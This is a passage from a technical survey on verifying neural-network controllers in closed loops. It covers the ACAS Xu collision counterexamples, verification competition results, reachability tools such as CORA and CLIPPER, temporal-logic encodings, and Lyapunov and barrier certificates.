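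Neither property depends on the plant, so the results would be the same for any plant. If we replace the factor 1.2 with 2, all the network checks still pass, but under the same controller a small state grows by 30% per step and every run that does not start at exactly zero diverges. A network that always outputs zero would do even better on the checks, since it is perfectly robust and stays within every actuator limit, but with it the original plant diverges from every nonzero start.

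Conditions on the network's output in a particular situation, such as π(e) ≤ 0 on [0, 2], are more informative, but they don't guarantee how the closed loop behaves either. A command of −0.01 at x = 2 has the right sign, but the state still grows to 2.39 at the next step.

### The case of ACAS Xu

The same gap appeared in ACAS Xu, the drone system. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware, and the 45 networks compressed the table to under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. The advisories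 are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. Four of the properties show the range of outcomes:

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not win | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
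| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, "strong right" wins | Proved for the one network tested |
| If vertical separation is large, no strong turn wins | Ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample after 11 hours |

These properties are reasonable to check, but they don't establish that the aircraft won't collide. The first property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The property tests whether the network's output is sensible, but no output can keep two aircraft at the same altitude from passing within 500 feet of each other. Katz and colleagues knew about this limitation and suggested combining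 their method with earlier work on the lookup table to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzes the closed loop. Its assumptions make the controller's task easier, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range, and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

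Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. Under a fixed advisory, the aircraft's motion over one second is linear and reversible, so they could compute exactly where the aircraft were one second before a set of collision states. Only the earlier states in which the network would have issued that advisory matter. To find them, Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run it on each one without computing bounds on neurons. The procedure steps back second by second until no earlier states remain or it reaches an allowed starting state. If it reaches one, the rounded system has a collision, and Bak and Tran replayed that start in the original system to check whether it also led to a collision. If it didn't, they refined the grid and tried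 again.

A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to trace back. The search usually found a collision in the original, unrounded system in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder comes up behind a slow drone that is already moving out of the way, and the system turns the drone back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction wraps around from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the angle a likely cause. A local robustness check would not catch the problem, because the two directions are nearly identical in the air but at opposite ends of the network's input range.

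Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second, the original system has a collision. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The collisions that Bak and Tran found don't depend on either simplification.

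Random testing rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches had none.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, reached what looks like the opposite verdict. They chose ten encounters at equal altitude, let the drone start anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 feet, and proved with two different tools that it stays safe in all ten. Both results can be right, since the ten encounters cover only a small part of the operating range. (The loops also differ slightly: here the network runs every two seconds, not every second.)

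### How large a network can tools check?

Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP focuses on open-loop specifications. The 2026 VNN-COMP results need careful interpretation because the largest networks appear in the problems with the smallest input regions. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues. A query counts as settled if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

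| Benchmark | Inputs covered by one query | Number of inputs | Parameters | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Small changes to one photograph | Up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR100 | Small changes to one image | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | A box of encounters, in one case the full range | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| TLLVerifyBench | The full input box | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million, many of them zero | 32 of 32 |
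| cersyve | The full bounded state space | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |

The first two rows list local properties. They show that size alone does not make a network impossible to check, but not that anyone can check a controller with 138 million parameters over its whole operating range. The difficulty depends largely on how many neurons are unstable in the region. In the toy network, neither neuron is unstable within 0.1 of e = 0.5, so the network is linear there and the check is trivial, but both neurons are unstable over [−2, 2].

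Checking a property over the full input range is feasible mainly when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 pieces to check, but halving each of 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷², which is far too many. Many controllers take only a handful of numbers as input, so full-range checks can be feasible for them, but not for controllers that work from camera images.

Tools have become much better at verifying small networks since 2017. Reluplex needed about 50 hours for one of the ACAS Xu properties and timed out on the one that covers the full input range. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools are strong partly because they use splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that computes bounds but never splits, ran without a GPU and proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN.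 On cersyve, SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but none of the six proofs.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition's organizers counted one incorrect result for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### What open-loop checks are good for

These checks can't show that the loop is safe, but people put so much work into them partly because they find real faults. The counterexample that took Reluplex 11 hours to find was an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. A fault found this way can't result from a mistake in the plant's equations, because the check doesn't use them.

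Stronger proofs also need checks on the network alone. A tool that computes reachable sets has to bound the network's output at every step, over all the states the loop may have reached. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a proof shows that the taxiing controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula over a given input region, so an analysis of the loop can use the formula and the margin in place of the network. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. The quadrotor benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, is harder, even though its merged network has only 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 queries, 68 of them with proofs, and no other tool proved any.

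The toy loop shows how much a network-only result can contribute once we combine it with the plant. Linear relaxation gave −0.7e ≤ π(e) ≤ −0.35e for every e in [0, 2]. With no disturbance and a target of zero, adding 1.2x to each part gives

0.5x(k) ≤ x(k+1) ≤ 0.85x(k)

So a state in [0, 2] never becomes negative and shrinks by at least 15% at every step. Every run that starts there therefore stays there for all time and converges to zero. The plain output bound, −0.7 ≤ π(e) ≤ 0, also holds on [0, 2], but it is not enough to prove this, because it allows a command of zero at every state, which would make the state grow.

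## How far ahead can the whole loop be checked?

To check the plant and the network together, most tools compute which states the loop can reach after one control step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed horizon. Wang and colleagues explain that this approach is common because it works for many kinds of plant. An invariant would give a more general proof of safety, but invariants are hard to compute for nonlinear plants with many state variables. How far ahead a tool can step depends mostly on how fast its errors grow.

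### One control step at a time

The computation begins with the set of allowed starts, X₀. For each control step i, the tool does the following:

1. It encloses the network's outputs over the current set Xᵢ in a set Uᵢ.
2. It encloses the plant's motion during the step, from every state in Xᵢ and under every constant command in Uᵢ. The result is called a flowpipe, and it covers every moment between two readings.
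3. It encloses the states at the end of the step in a new set, Xᵢ₊₁, and starts again from there.

The loop is safe up to the horizon if no flowpipe touches the unsafe set. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the tool looks for a step at which the whole computed set lies inside the goal. This is stricter than the usual specification, which lets runs from different initial states reach the goal at different times. If some runs pass through a small goal at step 10 and the rest at step 12, the specification holds, but the computed set is never entirely inside the goal, so the basic method is inconclusive.

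In the toy loop with starts in [2, 3], the command is −0.7 throughout the set, so the next set is [1.7, 2.9], followed by [1.34, 2.78] and [0.908, 2.636]. All three are exact. Errors appear only once the command starts to vary with the state, which is when the feedback matters most.

### Why the computed sets grow

Suppose the starting states are in [−0.1, 0.1]. The loop halves every state in this range, so the true next set is [−0.05, 0.05]. Bounding the network and the plant separately gives a wider set. The network's outputs are exactly [−0.07, 0.07], the plant's own term, 1.2x, is in [−0.12, 0.12], and adding the two intervals gives [−0.19, 0.19]. The sum is too wide because it includes the case where x = 0.1 and the command is +0.07, although the network's command at 0.1 is −0.07.

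So the computed interval grows by a factor of 1.9 while the true one shrinks by half:

| Step | Computed set | True set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 1 | ±0.19 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | ±0.36 | ±0.025 |
| 3 | ±0.69 | ±0.0125 |
| 4 | ±1.30 | ±0.00625 |
| 8 | ±6.46 | ±0.0004 |

After step 4, the limit on the command slows the growth a little, but by step 8 the tool can no longer prove that the state stays in [−5, 5]. The bounds on the network were exact for the first four steps, so a better network verifier would not have helped in those steps. The error comes from treating the state and the command as independent.

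Splitting the starting set helps only a little, because each piece still gets 1.9 times wider at every step. Keeping every piece at most 0.2 wide after 20 steps would take about 376,000 pieces, even with one state variable.

Early closed-loop tools bounded the network's outputs and passed the bounds to an existing tool for the plant. Manganaris and colleagues report that these methods often had large over-approximation errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of interaction between controller and plant. Still, this approach can use well-engineered tools for both the network and the plant, and its soundness follows easily from theirs.

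A related error, the wrapping effect, appears with several state variables, even without a network. Suppose a plant with two variables rotates its state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth at every step. A square of starting states with side 1 becomes a tilted square with side 0.8. If the tool stores only upright boxes, the smallest box that contains the tilted square has side 1.13, and the next step rotates that whole box, including corners that no run can reach. After 20 steps, the true square has a side of about 0.01 and the box has a side of about 12.

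### Keeping the dependencies

The cure for both problems is to store more than a range. If the tool records that the command is −0.7x, it can add the two terms before it computes any range, and 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x gives the exact answer. After four steps the state is 0.0625x(0), so the computed set is ±0.00625. A disturbance can be a symbol too. With pushes of up to 0.1, the state after four steps is

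x(4) = 0.0625x(0) + 0.125w(0) + 0.25w(1) + 0.5w(2) + w(3)

which gives ±0.194, again the exact range. This is symbolic propagation. It works so neatly here because the toy loop is linear near zero. Nonlinear plants and unstable neurons need an approximation, plus some way to keep track of its error.

A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. For example, for angles between −0.1 and 0.1, sin(x) is x plus a number in [−0.00017, 0.00017]. When a tool passes Taylor models through the network and the plant, it gets the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a remainder. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation, and their tool, POLAR-Express, builds it one network layer at a time. In their 2023 comparison with six other tools, POLAR-Express was the fastest and gave the tightest sets.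 The polynomials take a lot of computation when there are many variables.

The remainder can cause the same problem again, because it is an ordinary interval. If the state's remainder is ±r, and the plant multiplies it by 1.2 and the controller by −0.7, adding the two results gives ±1.9r instead of ±0.5r. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *POLAR* that remainders grow rapidly in this way as standard Taylor models pass through a network. They kept the remainders symbolic through the network's linear maps so that opposite terms can still cancel. They also replaced the Taylor expansion at each neuron with a different kind of polynomial, because ReLU has a corner at zero and cannot be expanded there.

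CORA stores its sets as polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Variables can share a factor, which preserves the dependency between them. If x = 0.1α and u = −0.07α, with the same α, then 1.2x + u = 0.05α. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can describe curved sets such as the parabolic arc formed by the points (α, α²). Any ordinary zonotope that contains this arc also contains a good deal of space around it.

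*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces each unstable ReLU with a parabola and an error interval. If the neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 1, the parabola is (z + 1)²/4 and the error interval has width 0.25, half the width needed with the best straight line. However, every layer adds terms to the description of the set, so the description needs regular simplification in a deep network.

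For ReLU networks, one could compute the exact set of outputs instead of approximating it, but with v neurons this set can consist of 2ᵛ separate pieces. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early tools that did this had to merge the pieces after each control step to keep their number from growing, and that merging often brought back the large errors.

### What tools proved in the 2026 competition

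The yearly competition best shows how far ahead these methods can check the whole loop. In 2026, four tools tried 12 benchmarks with horizons between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The table leaves out immrax because it analyses continuous feedback. Two of the remaining three tools have not been described yet. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. All figures are from Sasaki and colleagues. A time in the last three columns is how long the tool took to prove the specification.

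| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50 steps) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with swinging weight, stay in a box | 4 | 20 s (20 steps) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Same cart, reach a goal (two controllers) | 4 | 5 s (10 steps) | 2.4 s, 4.7 s | 5.9 s, 7.1 s | 0.1 s, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50 steps) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
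| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20 steps) | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s (20 steps) | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s (20 steps) | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20 steps) | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30 steps) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 10 s (10 steps) | 3 cases proved, 5 violated | 3 cases proved, 5 violated | 2 cases proved, 2 violated |
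| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s (30 steps) | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 6 s (30 steps) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50 steps) | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s (500 steps) | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40 steps) | No proof | No proof | No proof |

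Verification time for the quadrotor depended heavily on the method. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach was not precise enough to verify the full starting set, in which the six position and velocity variables each range over ±0.4. It did find a proof for ±0.004, but that set has only a trillionth of the volume. Whether a tool can verify the quadrotor therefore depends on the starting set.

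The cart and pole is hard for a different reason. The network runs every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second horizon contains 500 control steps, ten times as many as any other benchmark in the table. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent steps make the computed sets too large. The specification is also demanding, since the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the radius of the starting set to 40% of its original value in every dimension, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume.

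Nobody proved the docking benchmark for its full starting set. The plant is linear and has only four variables, so Sasaki and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. It requires the spacecraft's speed to stay below 0.2 + 2n·d, where d is the distance to the other craft and n = 0.001027. The nonlinearity may not be the only cause. In the closest and fastest starting states, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an error of about 2% makes the proof fail. JuliaReach found a proof with the same nonlinear formula when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. CORA's computed set also exploded over time, and the formula cannot have caused that because it is only compared with the set.

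Some specifications are false. In the airplane benchmark, a run from the top corner of the starting box leaves the safe set within seven control steps. In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, the specification covers every acceleration a pilot might choose after an advisory, but the tools checked it only under a fixed rule for the pilot, such as always choosing the middle of the allowed accelerations. A violation under such a rule also violates the full specification, but a proof covers only pilots who follow the rule. Three of the four initial climb rates led to a violation under at least one rule.

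Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware and included a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same problems. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

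The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The next system suggests that the network isn't what limits closed-loop tools, even though open-loop verifiers handle much larger networks than these.

### Reasoning about many steps at once

CLIPPER, a tool Akinwande and colleagues presented in 2026, applies the methods of open-loop verifiers to the closed loop. It unrolls the loop into one long chain of plants and networks. A verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN already encloses each neuron between two linear functions, and CLIPPER does the same for the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations. To bound a term over a box, it computes upper and lower values on a grid of points, then fits one linear function below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. Plant and network then have the same form, so linear bounds can pass through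 the entire chain.

By default, CLIPPER still computes a separate box for each step, because this takes little computation. If a box fails the check, the tool bounds the state at that step directly in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. This keeps the dependencies that the boxes lost.

If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. An open-loop verifier can split only the network's inputs or its neurons, but CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate step. For example, one subproblem might cover runs whose heading at step 15 is below some value, and the other would cover the rest. On two benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the starting set, using 96 subproblems in each case. Splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter but took 15 to 25% longer.

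CLIPPER reportedly solved ten of the 12 problems it was tested on from the competition's 2025 suite. Four of the 12 specifications are false, and for those "solving" means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight true specifications. CORA, the strongest rival, solved eight problems by the same count, including five proofs of true specifications. CLIPPER therefore proved only one more specification than CORA, the one for attitude control. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems.

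These results aren't directly comparable with the competition's, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced each continuous plant with a different, discrete system. They used the forward Euler method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each control step. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved three of the four specifications that are false for the discrete systems, namely the single pendulum and both versions of the cart's goal task. CORA also proved the quadrotor and attitude control specifications in the competition, but proved neither for the discrete systems.

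CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how much it would tighten the bounds. On all the competition benchmarks, it split states rather than neurons. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but just seven were unstable in the first pass over the horizon. Most of the error came from the plant's nonlinear terms. A better network verifier would therefore help little for controllers of this size, although that could change with larger networks.

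CLIPPER's main weakness is its use of boxes, which are prone to the wrapping effect when the set of states rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which uses more flexible sets, was faster on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. With the standard navigation controller, CORA took 265 seconds and CLIPPER took 865.

### Requirements with an order and deadlines

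The specifications so far have been either to avoid one set or to reach another. Many tasks are more complicated. A robot may have to visit one region between steps 5 and 8, then another some steps later, while avoiding an obstacle the whole time. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a notation for such requirements. In STL, G[a,b] means "at every step from a to b" and F[a,b] means "at some step from a to b".

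STL also assigns each run a number, its robustness, which measures by what margin the run meets the requirement. A positive value means that the run meets it. Suppose the toy loop must keep |x| ≤ 3 for 20 steps and have |x| ≤ 0.1 at least once in that time. The value of the first part is the minimum of 3 − |x(k)| over those steps, and the value of the second is the maximum of 0.1 − |x(k)|. The robustness is the smaller of the two values. From x(0) = 2, the first part gives 1 and the second almost 0.1, so the robustness is just under 0.1.

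Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, noticed that ReLU neurons can do this calculation. The minimum of two numbers takes four of them:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

The first two terms add up to a + b, and the last two subtract the distance between a and b. A similar formula gives the maximum. Combining numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, turns any STL formula with a bounded horizon into a network whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Hashemi and colleagues call this network STL2NN and attach it to the unrolled loop. The combined network takes the starting state as input and outputs the robustness, so the whole closed loop can be checked by bounding that output to see whether it is positive for every allowed start.

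An exact answer requires a plant that is linear or is itself a ReLU network. In most of their examples, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to imitate the plant, so the proofs apply to that network rather than the plant. One of these plants has two state variables and must reach a region within 100 steps while avoiding two other regions. The unrolled loop has 900 layers, and the formula adds 15. An exact analysis took 1,167 seconds and put the robustness between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves the requirement because both bounds are positive. An approximate analysis took 35 seconds, but its range, from −0.032 to 0.026, includes negative values, so it doesn't show whether the requirement holds.

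The formula adds few layers, but it can still make the proof take much longer. For one small loop, a requirement to visit two regions in order took 78 seconds to prove. Adding a third region raised the time to 1,955 seconds, and adding a fourth raised it to 2,369. Changing the last deadline by one step made the requirement false, and the exact analysis detected this.

Hashemi and colleagues also describe a way to prove a property for a whole box of starting states from a finite number of simulated runs. It needs a bound L on how fast the robustness can change with the starting state. If the robustness is at least ρ at every corner of the box, and the box's diagonal is shorter than ρ/L, then the robustness is positive throughout the box. In the toy loop, one step can stretch the distance between two runs by at most 1.2 times, so over 20 steps L is at most 1.2²⁰, or about 38. For the requirement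 |x| ≤ 3 and starts in [−2, 2], every run has a robustness of at least 1, so 155 evenly spaced runs, less than 1/L apart, prove the property for the whole interval. The same spacing in six dimensions would take about 14 trillion runs. Hashemi and colleagues used the method for loops with two to six state variables, but got no conclusive results for general nonlinear plants because their bounds were too loose.

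An STL formula can imitate convergence over a finite stretch of time. One of their examples requires the state to enter a series of ever smaller regions and to be in the smallest from step 44 to step 60, but sets no condition after step 60. To prove that the requirement holds, they split the starting set into 25 pieces, and each piece took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes to verify.

### Training a controller that is easier to check

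Two controllers can perform the same task but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The competition's navigation benchmark tests this with two controllers for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The designers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of states, so that each update accounted for all the small errors the measured state might contain.

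CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller, a far larger speed-up than any that came from improvements to the tools themselves between 2025 and 2026.

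The verifier can also run inside the training loop. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute the reachable sets with a fast, imprecise method at every training iteration. The bounds on these sets are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce a penalty on sets that overlap an obstacle, are centred far from the goal, or have a large volume.

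Much of the improvement comes from the volume term. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a unicycle with the same penalties except for the weight on volume, which was 4 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The two behaved almost identically in simulation, but the computed sets were much tighter for the first. In another experiment, a simple linear controller steered every sampled run past the obstacles, but its computed sets overlapped one obstacle, so the fast method couldn't prove it safe. The computed sets of a neural controller trained in the same way avoided the obstacles for all 24 steps. The approach also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps.

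But training cannot make every analysis work. If the toy controller had slope −g near zero, using separate intervals for state and command would multiply the width by 1.2 + g at each step. No positive g makes this less than 1.2, and the plant needs a g above 0.2 to be stable. Training helps only when the verifier keeps at least some of the link between state and command. The penalties also don't guarantee the result. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a trained controller may still violate its specification, so the final proof has to come from a check after training.

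### What happens after the horizon

A correct bounded proof can miss a later failure, as the toy loop's run from 3.51 showed. Likewise, if states of 4 or more are unsafe, a run from 3.6 is safe for eight steps and reaches an unsafe state at the ninth.

A longer horizon catches this failure but not every failure like it. With a horizon of 100 steps, a trajectory that starts five billionths above 3.5 passes the check, then crosses 4 at step 102. For any finite horizon, some trajectories that start just above 3.5 pass the check and fail later.

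A proof that covers a limited time can be enough, because many missions end. If a robot only has to drive for 6 seconds and then switches off, a 6-second proof covers the whole mission. An emergency braking system is an even better case, because the danger is over once the car has stopped. Akinwande and colleagues analyse such a system, whose controller works from simulated camera images. The specification requires the car to stop before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero, and its behaviour after stopping doesn't matter.

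Even when a run has a natural end, a tool may not be able to analyse that far ahead. The braking controller runs 20 times a second. An earlier study by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could analyse at most three control steps (0.15 seconds) before rounding the result back to whole cells. It left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, some by a simple argument about stopping distances that needed no analysis of the network, and 2,752 remain undecided.

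The reply also doesn't apply to controllers that keep running. The quadrotor in the competition has to hold its altitude, but the proof covers only the first 5 seconds. A cruise controller may run for hours. We could split a long run into short missions and prove each one separately, but every mission would have to end in a state from which the next is allowed to start.

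## How can a one-step check give a guarantee for all time?

Control theorists call a set of states invariant if every control step that starts in the set also ends in it. Each step then ends where the next may start, so a proof about one step guarantees that a system starting in the set stays there for all time. The proof needs only one copy of the controller, however long the loop runs, whereas unrolling the loop over 500 steps needs 500 copies.

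### From one step to all steps

A state that starts in an invariant set stays there, but it may not converge. For example, if a loop never moves its state, every set is invariant. To prove convergence, we also need a quantity V(x) that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the toy loop with no disturbance, the obvious choice is V(x) = |x|.

When |x| is at most 1, the loop halves V. When |x| is above 1, it becomes 1.2|x| − 0.7, so V falls by 0.7 − 0.2|x|, which is positive as long as |x| is below 3.5. So V falls at every state with 0 < |x| < 3.5. For any c below 3.5, the level set |x| ≤ c is invariant, because leaving it would require V to rise.

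A quantity can keep falling without reaching zero, however. The sequence 1 + 1/k falls forever and never gets below 1. The usual condition is therefore that V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, which gives

V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ · V(x(0))

by induction, and the right-hand side tends to zero. On [−3, 3] the smallest fractional fall is at the ends, where 3 becomes 2.9, so κ = 1/30. The formula then guarantees that every run from [−3, 3] is within 0.1 of zero by step 101. The true figure is 13, and the bound is looser because it assumes the slowest rate of fall at every step. On the larger set |x| ≤ c the fraction is 0.7/c − 0.2 (for c above 1), which shrinks to nothing as c approaches 3.5.

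### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

V is a Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the idea in 1892. Write g for one step of the closed loop, so that x(k+1) = g(x(k)), and x* for the rest point. Li and colleagues give these conditions on an invariant set S:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other x in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every x in S, for some κ > 0.

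If these conditions hold, every run that starts in S converges to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which this happens, and S is a certified part of it.

A barrier function proves only safety. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the set where the state must stay and negative outside it. In continuous time, h must never fall faster than the rate αh, for some fixed α > 0. Close to the boundary, h is nearly zero, so it can hardly fall and the state cannot cross. The discrete-time condition is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. In the toy loop, h(x) = 3 − |x| satisfies this on [−3, 3].

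A barrier function h shows that the loop meets the ideal specification's requirement that x(k) is in the safe set at every step, provided that all allowed starts have h ≥ 0 and all states with h ≥ 0 are safe. A Lyapunov function V shows that the error ends up small, as the specification also requires, but only for a fixed target and only if the loop comes to rest close enough to it. For example, when the toy controller is told to hold the state at 0.5, the function |x − 0.7| halves at every step near the rest point. This function is a valid certificate, but it proves convergence to 0.7, not to the target. If a level set of V lies inside the safe set, V also proves safety for starts in that level set.

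With a disturbance, V can no longer fall all the way to zero. Li and colleagues handle this case by allowing V to rise a little:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(k)) + ψ(w(k)), with ψ(w(k)) never above ν

The level set V ≤ ρ is then invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the toy loop with pushes of up to 0.1, we take ψ(w) = |w| and ν = 0.1. On |x| ≤ 3 we have κ = 1/30, so ν/κ is exactly 3. The set is therefore invariant but with no margin, and a constant push of 0.1 holds a state at 3 forever.

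A run that starts strictly inside the set [−3, 3] eventually gets close to zero and stays there. While |x| is between 1 and 3, its worst-case next value is 1.2|x| − 0.6, so the gap between |x| and 3 grows by at least a fifth at every step, and |x| drops below 1 after finitely many steps. Below 1, κ = ½ and ν/κ = 0.2, so the run converges to the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 and eventually stays within 0.21 of zero. With X₀ = [−2.9, 2.9], S = [−3, 3] and ε = 0.21, this proves the whole ideal specification for a target of zero without simulating any run.

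### Writing the condition as a query

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN check a condition over a box, but a level set of V is usually not a box. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box B and then took the largest level set that fit inside it. In the toy loop with B = [−5, 5], that requirement fails at x = 4, where V rises to 4.1, even though V falls in most of the box.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced it with a condition that has a way out. For every x in B, they require that

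[ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B ] or V(x) ≥ ρ

For the toy loop, this condition holds with ρ = 3 and κ = 1/30, because x = 4 satisfies the alternative V(x) ≥ ρ. The certified set S consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ. From any state in S, the next state is in B and its V is no larger, so it is also in S, which proves that S is invariant.

This set can also be larger than the one the older method finds, because it may extend all the way to the faces of the box. Yang and colleagues give an example with V(x) = x₁² + x₂², a square box, and a loop whose two state variables shrink by a tenth at every step. The whole square is invariant, but the older method certifies only the inscribed circle, which covers 79% of the square's area. With eight variables, the inscribed ball would fill only 1.6% of the box.

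To write such a query for alpha-beta-CROWN, the user builds one program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The program takes a state x, runs the controller and the plant for one step, and returns V(x), V(g(x)) and g(x). The user then specifies the box and the condition and calls the verifier. Li and colleagues note that the plant may contain sines, exponentials and products, which the tool bounds along with the networks. A continuous-time condition also involves the gradient of V, so the tool adds the gradient computation to the program and bounds it in the same way.

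The tool then checks the condition by branch and bound, as it would for a network alone. On each piece of the box it needs to prove only one side of the "or", so it can dismiss pieces far from the rest point by showing that V is at least ρ there.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

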